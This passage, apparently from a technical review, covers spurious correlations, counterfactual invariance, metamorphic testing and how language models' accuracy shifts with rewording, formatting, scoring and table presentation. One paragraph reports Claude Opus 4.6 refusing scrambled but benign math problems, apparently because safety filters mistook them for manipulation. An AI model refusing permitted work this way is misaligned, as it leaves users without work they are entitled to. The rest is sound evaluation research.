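Worked examples often worsened results in these tests. With them, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's score fell from 40.7% to 3.6% on the first version. But in *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 3.1 and Mistral models did poorly without examples and much better with them. Two differences in set-up may explain this. Madaan and colleagues used base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants and may need examples just to learn the answer format. Yuan and colleagues drew their examples from MNLI, where the misleading rule usually works.

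### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a tiny change calculated to make a particular model give a wrong answer. The change can be too small for a person to notice. One explanation is that it exploits patterns that do predict the label. *Predicting with High Correlation Features* (2019) describes these patterns as "non-robust" features, which separate the classes but match nothing that people perceive.

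A toy calculation shows how a rule that is accurate on unaltered images can fail after a small change to every pixel. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and a label $y$ of +1 or −1, and each pixel equals $0.03y$ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but the sum of all the pixels has a mean of $300y$ and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. Shifting every pixel by $-0.06y$, which is small compared with the noise, changes the mean of the sum to $-300y$, and the same rule is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

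Resistance to adversarial attacks is a different property from invariance to presentation. An attacker uses the model to compute a small change to the input, whereas swapping two columns is done without reference to the model and can change the input a lot. For example, the swap changes the first entry for house 6 from 100 to 15.

### Counterfactual invariance

In each of these cases an attribute of the input moved the prediction when it should not have. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give this requirement a definition. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the label and $Z$ the attribute that should not matter. Write $X(z)$ for the input that would have existed had $Z$ been $z$ and all else the same. Counterfactual invariance means that the output of the predictor $f$ is the same whichever two values $z$ and $z'$ we compare:

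$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')),$$

apart from cases with probability zero. The equation resembles the one for invariance under reordering. The difficulty is that $X(z')$ usually does not exist. A customer who liked a pair of shoes wrote one review, and nobody has the review that the same customer would have written after disliking them.

Veitch and colleagues therefore ask how an invariant predictor would behave on existing data. The answer depends on the direction of cause and effect, as they illustrate with two tasks.

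- **Review helpfulness.** The input is the text of a product review, the label is how many readers marked it as helpful, and $Z$ is whether the review is positive. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the label. This is the causal direction.
- **Film ratings.** The input is again a review, the label is the reviewer's star rating, and $Z$ is the film's genre. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so the label causes the input. This is the anti-causal direction. Replacing "Adam Sandler" (comedy) by "Hugh Grant" (romance) should not change the predicted rating.

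In both tasks, $Z$ can be linked to the label without causing it. This can happen through confounding, where something else influences both. If books attract both kinder reviews and more generous voters, positive reviews will look more helpful. It can also happen through selection. If the data include only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, horror will look like a well-rated genre.

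An invariant predictor can use only the part of the text that $Z$ does not affect. The paper's Theorem 3.2 follows from how that part relates to $Z$ in each situation. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and | means "among cases with the same".

| Situation | What invariance implies |
|---|---|
| The label causes the input | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| The input causes the label, possibly with confounding but no selection | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
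| The input causes the label, possibly with selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

"Purely spurious" means that $Z$ and the part of the text that $Z$ does not affect contain all the information the text has about the label. In the film task, the distribution of predictions may therefore differ between genres overall, but it should be the same across genres for films with the same rating. In the helpfulness task with confounding, predictions should have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews.

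Imposing the wrong condition can discard useful information. Suppose that half the films are horror and half romantic comedies, and that 30% of the horror films and 70% of the comedies are good. A perfect predictor labels 30% of the horror films and 70% of the comedies good. It satisfies the condition for film ratings, since it makes no errors in either genre, but violates $f(X) \perp Z$. A predictor that satisfies $f(X) \perp Z$ must label the same share $q$ of each genre good. It would then mislabel at least $q - 0.3$ of the horror films and $0.7 - q$ of the comedies, which averages to 20% of all films and limits accuracy to 80%.

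Even the right independence condition does not guarantee invariance, because it constrains the overall pattern of predictions, whereas invariance concerns each case. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example with two fair coins, $Z$ and $U$. Let the output be 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. The output is 1 half the time whether $Z$ shows heads or tails, so it is independent of $Z$, yet turning over $Z$ alone always changes it. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often a non-constant yes-or-no predictor changes its answer when $Z$ changes. They also show that, with discrete variables, the only invariant predictors in almost all causal models are those that ignore everything $Z$ influences. If $Z$ influences every input, the predictor must give the same answer in every case.

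Invariance protects a predictor when the spurious link changes. Veitch and colleagues consider a new setting in which cause and effect and the overall shares of the labels stay the same, but confounding or selection differs. They prove that if the label causes the input, the invariant predictor with the lowest error in training is also the best invariant predictor in the new setting. If the input causes the label, the result needs further assumptions, including that the association is purely spurious. The best invariant predictor is not always the best predictor overall. For example, a phrase that appears only in favourable reviews of comedies guarantees a good rating in every setting, but an invariant predictor cannot use it because the phrase depends on genre.

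Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training loss, based on the distance between the distributions of predictions for different values of $Z$, either overall or separately for each label. They tested it on BERT with Amazon reviews of clothing and shoes. In one experiment they marked common words, turning "the" into "thexxxxx" for one value of $Z$, and linked the mark to the rating. After training with the penalty that fits this anti-causal task, swapping the marks changed 1.4% of the predicted labels. The best result with the other penalty was 2.8%, and weighting it heavily reduced accuracy.

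They also swapped positive and negative adjectives in real reviews, with sentiment as $Z$. One task was to predict whether the product carried the tag "Clothing". Training with the mismatched penalty made this predictor more sensitive to the swap than training without a penalty did. Swapping adjectives only approximates the review that a displeased customer would have written, so this test of invariance is approximate.

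The helpfulness experiment directly varied the spurious link between positive reviews and helpfulness. In the training data, 30% of positive reviews counted as helpful. When that share rose to 80% in the test data, an ordinary predictor did worse than chance. Predictors trained with the matching penalty did much better on that test data, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data.

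### Training against a known shortcut

The penalty works only if the data include $Z$ or a stand-in for it, such as the star rating for sentiment. Other remedies vary in how much information they require.

Group-robust training splits the data by label and attribute, for example into contradictions with and without the word "not", and likewise for the other labels. It then minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

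$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(X), Y) \mid \text{group } g\big].$$

A classifier that treats every "not" as a sign of contradiction may do well on average, but it fails on sentence pairs that contain "not" and agree. Training to minimize the loss on the worst-performing group gives that failure the most weight. The standard version of this method, group DRO, needs a group label for every training example, as *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out. Just Train Twice needs group labels only for a small validation set. It trains one model, then trains again with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong, so it needs enough errors to learn from. Ravuru and Srivastava left it out of a test on online comments because BERT got only about 3% of them wrong.

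Last-layer retraining assumes that the network has already learned the right features but gives too much weight to the wrong ones. It freezes every layer except the last and refits that layer on data with groups of equal size. In CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, mentions of some identities correlate with toxicity. Ravuru and Srivastava used automatically discovered text patterns instead of hand-made group labels, and last-layer retraining raised accuracy in the worst identity group from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. On language inference, it did not improve robustness and lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points. No method they compared performed best on both tasks.

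The *Clever Hans* paper adds that small groups represent their members poorly and that the method works poorly with several shortcuts at once. Two labels and five yes-or-no attributes already make 64 groups.

Invariant risk minimisation needs data from several environments, such as hospitals or countries, with each example labelled by environment, but nobody has to name the spurious attribute. The method tries to learn a representation of the input on which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. Suppose 90% of images with grass show a cow in one country and 60% do in another. No single classifier can give grass the right weight in both, so the representation should drop the grass and keep the shape of the animal.

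In practice the gains have been modest. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) cites fair comparisons in which no tested algorithm of this kind clearly beat ordinary training, and work showing that optimising for invariance does not necessarily produce it. The paper also argues that removing spurious correlations may not be enough, because networks can learn features that have no correlation with the label.

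A network may contain a unit that responds to cows but not to camels. Each training step on a cow picture adds a little of the whole picture, including the background, to the unit's weights. Camel pictures would subtract the background again, but the unit does not respond to them, so the background accumulates. If the backgrounds later change, the unit responds less to cows. Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens in a two-layer network with the common ReLU activation, but not in a linear network, where the background contributions from cows and camels cancel.

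### What a simulated table does not contain

In the simulated data of Liu and colleagues, as noted earlier, the names reveal nothing about the random weights. They cannot have a spurious correlation with the label either, because the first variable has the name "X0" in every row:

$$P(Y \mid \text{first name is X0}) = P(Y).$$

The same is true of the column order, which is constant across rows. Some columns matter more than others because their random weights are larger, not because of their position. When new names change GPT-4o-mini's error, the model cannot have learned from this table that names predict the outcome.

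The remedies above do not help when the attribute, here naming style, has one value throughout the training data. Splitting the data by naming style produces no new groups, so group-robust training has no contrast between styles to use. Balancing the data by naming style before refitting the last layer changes nothing. With a single environment, invariant risk minimisation reduces to ordinary training. Writing out the table in both naming styles would create groups, but the styles would be balanced across labels, so there would still be no correlation to break. Penalising differences in the model's response to the two versions could help. This is a form of consistency training, which a later section covers.

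Sensitivity to irrelevant changes is easier to test on tables than on customer reviews, because the counterfactual input is available. A tester can rename a table's columns and run the model again, but can't obtain the review a customer would have written in other circumstances. With tables, the tester can therefore compare $f(X(z))$ with $f(X(z'))$ case by case, without relying on the indirect conditions that fail in the two-coin example.

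The shortcut explanation could still hold if the correlation comes from pretraining. If tables on the web tend to put their most informative columns first, a language model might learn this pattern and give the first column of a new table too much weight. Broad pretraining does not prevent shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 kinds of spurious correlation from GPT-4o's errors on questions about images. The best of 15 models with image input answered only 37.1% of the resulting questions correctly, although selecting for one model's errors makes the test unusually hard.

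Language models may be sensitive to column order in tables because they learned from training data that variables listed first matter more, but this is unproven. If it is true, predictions across many random tables should follow whichever variable comes first more closely than its weight justifies. The sensitivity measure of Liu and colleagues cannot show this, because it records how far the average error moves, not which column gained influence. The sensitivity could also arise without any spurious correlation. A transformer computes something different for each text, and training may not have forced the results for two equivalent texts to agree. The 100 BERT models show how much training can leave undetermined, even when the data lean heavily one way.

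Whether a model learned a spurious correlation in pretraining matters more for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it. If it did, a chatbot's user can neither inspect nor rebalance the corpus that contains the correlation, but further training on varied examples may still help. In the *SpuriVerse* experiments, fine-tuning on synthetic images that emphasised spurious correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, and the improvement carried over to kinds of correlation absent from the fine-tuning data.

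## How sensitivity to irrelevant changes is tested and measured

A tester can ask a language model for the missing price in the house table, swap two columns, ask again and compare the two answers. The tester doesn't need to know the true price. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and introduced it in 1998 for programs whose correct output is unknown or hard to determine.

### Metamorphic testing

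Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, divide the procedure into four steps. For the house table they would be:

1. Choose a source input, here the table with its columns in the original order.
2. Transform it into a follow-up input by swapping area and age in every row.
3. Run the model on both inputs.
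4. Check whether the outputs stand in the expected relation. Here the two prices should be equal.

The rule behind the last step is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication, which for two inputs is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{in}}(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_{\text{out}}(f(x_1), f(x_2)).$$

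A test can specify a relation between two inputs and the relation that should then hold between their outputs. For invariance, the input relation could be "$x_2$ is a reordering of $x_1$" and the output relation $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$. Equivariance fits the same form, and so do looser rules. In sentiment analysis, for example, replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark should make the predicted feeling stronger.

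*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), which describes the team's testing tool, gives an example in which GPT-4o was asked which geological features glaciers form. It was given a text saying that a glacier forms in an area called a cirque, and told to reply "unknown" if the text did not contain the answer. GPT-4o replied "unknown", but after the tool added extra spaces it replied "cirque". The two replies cannot both be right, so the tool could report a fault before anyone had worked out that "unknown" was correct.

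Language researchers also developed tests of this kind under other names. CheckList, a method from 2020, includes invariance tests. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) describes these as changing an input in ways that preserve its label and expecting the same prediction. In contrast sets, also from 2020, an expert edits a test item just enough to change its correct answer, and the model's answer should change too. Using both makes sense because a predictor that ignores its input passes every invariance test but fails on contrast sets.

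Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks. Most require the answer to stay the same when the input changes, and the next largest group requires it to differ. The team implemented 36 relations and ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. On average, 18% of the tests failed. The failure rate was 12% for answering questions about a text and 32% for naming the relation between two people or things in a text.

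The datasets came with correct answers, so Cho and colleagues could check what the method misses. In roughly 27% of the tests, the relation held even though the model's answer to the original input was wrong. In another 11%, the relation failed although the original answer was right, so ordinary testing on the original inputs would not have revealed the problem.

### False alarms

A failed relation is evidence of a fault only if the rewrite preserved the answer. For a program that squares numbers, the relation $(-x)^2 = x^2$ always holds, so a tester can apply it without judgement. Paraphrasing a sentence preserves the answer less reliably. Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 failures by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults.

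Bad rewrites were the most common cause of false alarms. One relation, which introduces a spelling mistake, turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?". Other false alarms occurred because the software compared answers by scoring their similarity. It sometimes failed to match "unknown" with a longer phrase that meant the same, and it treated "son" and "successor" as conflicting descriptions of how Charles II was related to Charles I. Cho and colleagues found that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

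Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, show how much invalid rewrites can inflate measured sensitivity. They tested small models fine-tuned for classification, including DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on film reviews. Deleting the word with the most influence on the prediction, which in a film review may well be the word that expresses the opinion, changed DistilBERT's prediction 17.57% of the time. When the researchers kept only fluent rewrites that another model classified as both implying the original sentence and following from it, the rate fell to 1.71%.

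The lower figure is not exact either. According to human judgements, 179 of the 189 rewrites that passed the meaning filter preserved the label, but so did 66 of the 108 that it rejected. The filter also accepts some doubtful rewrites, such as "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" for "It provides a fresh perspective".

Tests on tables mostly avoid this problem, because a program can reorder columns as exactly as it can change the sign of a number.

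### What each measure hides

Suppose a model predicts whether each of four houses costs more than 250,000 euros, once with the data columns in their original order and once with two of them swapped.

| House | Correct answer | Original order | Columns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | no | no | yes |
| C | yes | no | yes |
| D | yes | no | no |

The model gets two of the four right each time, so its accuracy is 50% before and after the swap. Yet half of its answers have changed. If $b$ is the share of items that go from right to wrong and $c$ the share that go from wrong to right, then

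$$\text{change in accuracy} = c - b, \qquad \text{flip rate} = b + c.$$

Here $b$ and $c$ are both 25%, so the change in accuracy is zero and the flip rate is 50%. This flip rate counts changes in correctness. Some studies instead count changes in the answer, which gives a higher rate whenever a model switches from one wrong answer to another. The two rates are the same here because there are only two possible answers.

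For numeric predictions, the change in average error can hide movement in the same way. If the true price is 270 and the prediction moves from 265 to 275, the error is 5 both times. The average movement of the predictions themselves,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |f(gx_i) - f(x_i)|,$$

is 10 in this case. It is always at least as large as the change in the mean absolute error. The 82% shift that Liu and colleagues reported therefore does not show how many individual predictions moved or in which direction.

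Testers who try many versions of a prompt often report the spread, which is the highest accuracy minus the lowest. Adding versions can raise the spread but never lower it, so a spread over 12 versions is not comparable with one over 100. The standard deviation of the accuracies does not tend to grow in this way, but it can obscure a single version with very low accuracy. If accuracy is 90% on eleven versions and 30% on the twelfth, the spread is 60 points and the standard deviation is about 17. Both measures are computed from averages over all items, so both would be zero for the four houses.

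The worst case over an orbit is a stricter measure, which counts an item as correct only if the model gets it right in every version. Only house A passes, so the score is 25%. This is the relevant score for someone who cannot control how files arrive. Most orbits are too large to run in full, so testers can only estimate this score, and trying more versions can lower the estimate but never raise it.

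When the purpose of a benchmark is to compare models, what matters is whether their ranking survives a change of prompt. Spearman's rank correlation measures this for $K$ models as

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{k} d_k^2}{K(K^2 - 1)},$$

where $d_k$ is the difference between model $k$'s ranks under the two prompts and there are no ties. If a new prompt costs every model 30 points, the ranking stays the same and $\rho$ is 1. With only four models the measure is also coarse. When two neighbours swap places, $\rho$ falls to 0.8, even if their accuracies differ by a tenth of a point.

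Some of these measures have misleading names. The "Stability" score that Golsefid uses is accuracy with extra weight on the inputs that changed most. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version therefore gets a Stability of zero, even though it is perfectly invariant.

### The noise floor

In the glacier example, the tool queried GPT-4o once with the original text and once with the extra spaces. The spaces might have caused the different answers, or GPT-4o might have answered differently the second time even without them. Language models usually pick each token partly at random. Always picking the most probable token reduces this variation, but Zheng and colleagues point out that differences in software and hardware can still change the output.

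Random variation alone can produce a high flip rate. If a model has the same probability $p$ of getting each item right on every run, two runs on the same input differ in correctness with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 18% for $p = 0.9$. Another model with 90% accuracy might always get the same nine items in ten right and the tenth wrong, so its flip rate would be zero. Testers therefore can't infer the noise floor from accuracy and have to measure it by rerunning unchanged inputs.

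One of the 36 relations that Cho and colleagues tested does this. It leaves the input as it is and requires the same answer.

| Change to the input | Failed tests |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Capitalisation | 10% |
| Extra spaces | 12% |
| Paraphrase | 17% |

The comparison is rough because the rows cover somewhat different mixes of tasks, but changing the capitalisation caused no more failures than leaving the input unchanged. More than half of the failures after paraphrasing may be due to chance or to the way the software compares answers.

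Cho and colleagues reran the 99,099 failed tests nine more times each, rather than using the unchanged inputs as a baseline, and concluded that randomness was not a major concern. Only 28% of these tests failed in all ten runs. By their figures, a test that failed once failed again in about six out of ten reruns, so a single failure is weak evidence that a particular input is a problem. Failing repeatedly does not prove that a fault is real either. Among the failures the team checked by hand, 46% of those caused by a bad rewrite failed in all ten runs, compared with 21% of genuine faults. This is to be expected, since a rewrite that changes the question will keep producing a different answer.

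### Counting only the answers that go wrong

Many tests start with only the items that the model got right and count how many it gets wrong after the change. In the example above, such a test would keep houses A and B and report that accuracy fell from 100% to 50%. It would leave out house C, where the swap turned a wrong answer into a right one. Accuracy on the selected items also falls by chance, because some of the original successes were lucky and a second run will lose them even if the input is unchanged.

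The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a 2026 competition, asks entrants to predict whether a model's correct answer to an olympiad mathematics problem will survive rewriting. Its labels depend on a right-to-wrong measure. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), who entered the competition with *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, describe the rule. Let $a_0$ be the model's accuracy over repeated attempts at the original problem and $a_\phi$ its accuracy on rewrites of type $\phi$. Only problems with $a_0 = 1$ get a label, which depends on the largest drop,

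$$\Delta = \max_\phi\,(a_0 - a_\phi).$$

The answer counts as robust if $\Delta$ is at most 0.10 and as spurious if $\Delta$ is at least 0.25. Problems with $\Delta$ between these values get no label.

Requiring success on every original attempt removes many lucky successes, but taking the largest of several drops makes the result more vulnerable to chance. Suppose a model solves a problem in 90% of attempts whatever the wording, and the testers make ten attempts at each version. About a third of the time, it will solve the original in all ten attempts. With seven types of rewrite, there is then a 40% chance that it will solve at least one of them seven times or fewer, which is enough to label the answer spurious. More attempts per version would reduce this risk, as would comparing the drops with those from repeated attempts at the original wording.

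Counting the answers that change from right to wrong after rewording is useful for deciding whether to trust a single correct answer, but it cannot show that rewording makes a model worse overall.

### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

Earlier studies reported that trivial changes to a prompt can have very large effects. In the best-known example, which Golsefid cites from Sclar and colleagues, formatting alone changed accuracy on a single task by up to 76 percentage points. If differences that large were typical of current models, most published benchmark scores would mean very little.

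In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this variation comes from how researchers score the answers. They had GPT-4o write 12 prompt templates that differed in wording, option labels and how they asked for the answer. They used these templates to test seven models on six benchmarks, and scored the responses in two ways. One was the traditional approach, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the permitted options on multiple-choice questions and, on some other benchmarks, uses a program to extract the answer and match it against the correct one. The other was to give another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the correct answer and the response, and have it judge whether the response was right.

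Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, was tested on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Under the traditional scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.005 and the average accuracy 90%. Guessing would give 25% on questions with four options, so under some templates the traditional scores evidently reflected almost none of Gemma-2's ability to answer the questions. The other open models showed the same pattern on this benchmark, except for Qwen-2, which was stable under both methods.

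A lenient judge could make a model look more stable than it is, so Hua and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of human annotators and found close agreement. They also repeated the ARC-Challenge analysis with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and most results barely changed. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, the standard deviation was 0.020 when it judged its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them, so the choice of judge can affect the result when differences are this small.

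Model rankings also became more consistent, but the improvement is smaller than it appears from the main figures, which cover all seven models for the judge and only the four open models for the traditional method. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, including a comparison of the two methods on the same four models.

| Benchmark | Traditional scoring, 4 models | Judge, same 4 models | Judge, 7 models |
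|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The ranking of the four models still often depends on the template on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, where the correlation is 0.50. Adding three stronger models probably raises the correlation because they stay near the top under every prompt.

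### Stable averages and unstable answers

The human annotators also provided item-level results. For each benchmark they took 50 questions and one model's answers under all 12 templates. The share of questions on which the model was either always right or always wrong was:

| Benchmark | Model | Same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
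| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |

Hua and colleagues read these figures as further evidence that templates matter little. But on GPQA Diamond, the answers to nearly half of the questions changed between right and wrong at least once.

These results are compatible with tiny standard deviations. Imagine a benchmark of 1,000 questions where the model's correctness is fixed on 860 and depends on a coin toss for each of the other 140 under every template. The standard deviation of its accuracy would be

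$$\frac{\sqrt{140 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}}{1000} \approx 0.006.$$

Gemma-2's result on ARC-Challenge was close to this, with 14% of the sampled questions unstable. So even when the standard deviation is 0.005, the wording may still decide one answer in seven.

However, agreement across 12 templates is a demanding test. If a model has an independent 98% chance of answering a question correctly under each template, it will be right all 12 times only 78% of the time. If all questions were alike, a chance of about 5% that any single answer deviates would produce the 52% on GPQA Diamond. The team used the most probable token at each step, which should keep random variation low, so the templates probably caused most of the changes. With 50 questions and one model per benchmark, the percentages are rough.

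Rigid scoring is not always a mistake, because whether a formatting error counts as an artefact depends on who or what has to read the reply. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, shows a model that is supposed to return a diagnosis in a JSON field named "answer". After a change of vocabulary in the prompt, the model gives the right diagnosis but names the field "My answer is". A human reader would accept this, but hospital software that looks for the field "answer" would find nothing.

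### Tests on reworded problems in 2026

Mathematics problems have one correct answer and are easy to score, so any sensitivity found on them is unlikely to come from the scoring. Golsefid produced thousands of variants of 100 grade-school word problems and checked that each variant kept the original numbers and answer. A reply counted as correct if its number was within 0.1% of the right one. The first row of the table gives accuracy on the original problems, with the weighted "Stability" scores below it, all in percent.

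| Version | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrased | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| New layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Typing errors | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences added | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |

The test used only 100 underlying problems, so differences of two or three points mean little. No model collapsed, meaning fell below 80% of its original accuracy, at any severity of paraphrasing or layout change. Of the two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini had trouble with irrelevant sentences and Phi-4-mini with typing errors. Because these scores are averages, answers that flipped from right to wrong could still be offset by others that flipped from wrong to right. Golsefid ran each original problem three times and averaged the results. The disagreement among those runs would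 have served as a noise floor, the amount that answers vary when the input stays the same.

Tests on harder problems produced larger drops, but their changes also made the text harder to read. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from AIME, an American competition for strong school students. The transformations included reversing words, interleaving two problems letter by letter and writing the text in a zigzag across a grid, and the model nearly always received instructions for undoing the change. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while open models lost up to 54%. Most of these transformations preserve the answer and all the information, so they count as irrelevant changes by the definition used here. But the model has to decode the text before it can do the mathematics, and a failure may come from either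 step. All the models did fairly well on the changes of wording that needed little decoding.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged them as attempts at manipulation. The refusals are a real effect of the changed input, but they are not evidence that the model reasons badly.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of ordinary rewording that affected strong models. GPT-5.2's accuracy on one olympiad problem fell from 100% to 60% after a rephrasing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on another fell from 60% to 30% after typing errors were added. The challenge's organisers chose these cases to show that such failures exist, so they are not evidence of how common the failures are. Ishraq and colleagues estimate, from only seven problems,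 that surface changes decided at most 10% of the robustness labels in the olympiad sample. The most frequent cause was an added premise that contradicted the rest of the problem, which is not an irrelevant change.

Results on medical questions are harder to interpret. Alkaeed tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and reports that they mostly withstood synonyms and paraphrases but often failed when the sentence structure changed or the prompt contained misleading cues. A program chose the synonyms by their similarity to the original term. One example substitution replaces "auscultation", listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it. Some of the failures may therefore be reasonable responses to a question whose meaning had changed.

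Some variation remains when a model judges the answers. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 12,000 instructions in ten ways each, then had one model answer them and another score the answers from 1 to 100. Scores varied across the versions, and instructions with higher average scores varied less. Part of that link comes from the scale, because scores that average 99 cannot have a standard deviation above 10. The rewrites also included unrelated background and vague words such as "roughly". A vaguer request can reasonably receive a different answer, so the variation does not reflect only sensitivity to irrelevant changes.

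These studies give little support to the claim that formatting alone typically changes a capable model's accuracy by tens of percentage points. Large effects remain where software scores or reads the answers rigidly, and in weaker models faced with typing errors or irrelevant text. The claim that individual answers change with the wording is better supported, because the human annotators found such changes even though they accepted any phrasing of a correct answer. How often this happens in the strongest current models is unclear, since the tests on them reported averages or selected cases.

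### Scoring a predicted number

Much of the dispute about scoring doesn't apply to numeric prediction. A program can read "265", "265.0" and "The price is 265" as the same value and compute the error from it, without deciding whether two phrases mean the same thing. The closest comparison is the MATH benchmark in Hua and colleagues, where traditional scoring already used algebra software to recognise equivalent answers. The results were about as stable under that scoring as with a model as judge, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 for both.

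A program can still misread the number in a model's reply. If the correct price is 265 in thousands of euros and the model replies "265,000", a program that ignores the unit records an error of 264,735. One such reply among 1,000 test houses adds about 265 to the mean absolute error, compared with a total of 4.8 for the regression on the training houses. A decimal comma, or a program that takes the last number in a long reply, can cause similar errors. Testers can easily find mistakes this large by checking the largest errors, and can limit their effect on the results by also reporting the median error. Testers also need a fixed rule for replies that contain no number, since dropping them could make a model look more accurate with the very format it handles badly.

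A model's answers can vary with the template even when scoring is careful. On MATH, where both methods agreed well, GPT-4.1-mini answered 32% of the sampled questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others.

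## Language models predicting numbers and classes from tables

The 82% shift in GPT-4o-mini's error comes from a task that Liu and colleagues deliberately made easy. The outcome in their simulated data is a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise, so if a language model predicts it poorly, the difficulty of the task is unlikely to be the reason. The inputs follow a normal distribution in one version of the data and an exponential distribution, which is lopsided and takes only positive values, in the other.

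### How well GPT-4o-mini fitted the data

Because of the noise, even predictions made with the exact ten weights would have a mean absolute error of about 0.08. Linear regression fitted to 4,000 rows also had an error of about 0.08. The table gives the errors on the 1,000 test rows.

| Method | Normal inputs | Exponential inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the training average | 1.533 | 1.587 |
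| Linear regression | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| Random forest | 0.557 | 0.485 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 10 examples in the prompt | 0.925 | 0.875 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 20 examples | 0.928 | 0.772 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 500 examples | 0.932 | 0.783 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on 4,000 rows | 0.122 | 0.131 |

With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini did better than a constant guess but worse than every trained method. It did no better with 500 examples than with 20, although 500 rows are more than enough to estimate ten weights. Fine-tuning brought it close to the regression. TabPFN, given 500 exponential rows, had an error of about 0.10.

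The plateau also occurs outside simulated data. *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (2026) compared a "mini" and a smaller "nano" language model with classical methods on real tables. Five examples lowered the language models' error, but adding more hardly helped. On numeric targets, the nano model's typical error was slightly worse than the error from always predicting the mean.

### Five changes to the same data

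Liu and colleagues then changed the presentation of the data in five ways:

- **Names:** "First_Variable", "Second_Variable" and so on replaced "X0", "X1" and so on.
- **Column order:** one random shuffle, the same for every row.
- **Rounding:** 10 decimal places instead of 15.
- **Format:** JSON fields instead of phrases such as "A data point has X0 …".
- **Row order:** the examples in the prompt in reverse. For fine-tuning, a new random seed, which feeds the training rows to the model in a different order.

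They measured sensitivity as the relative change in average error,

$$\frac{|\text{MAE}_{\text{base}} - \text{MAE}_{\text{change}}|}{\text{MAE}_{\text{base}}} \times 100\%.$$

For GPT-4o-mini and normal inputs, the results in percent were:

| Change | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 26.1 | 28.0 | 29.5 | 2.2 |
| Column order | 3.5 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 0.1 |
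| Rounding | 1.6 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Format | 5.7 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 23.8 |
| Row order | 34.0 | 25.9 | 9.8 | 5.1 |

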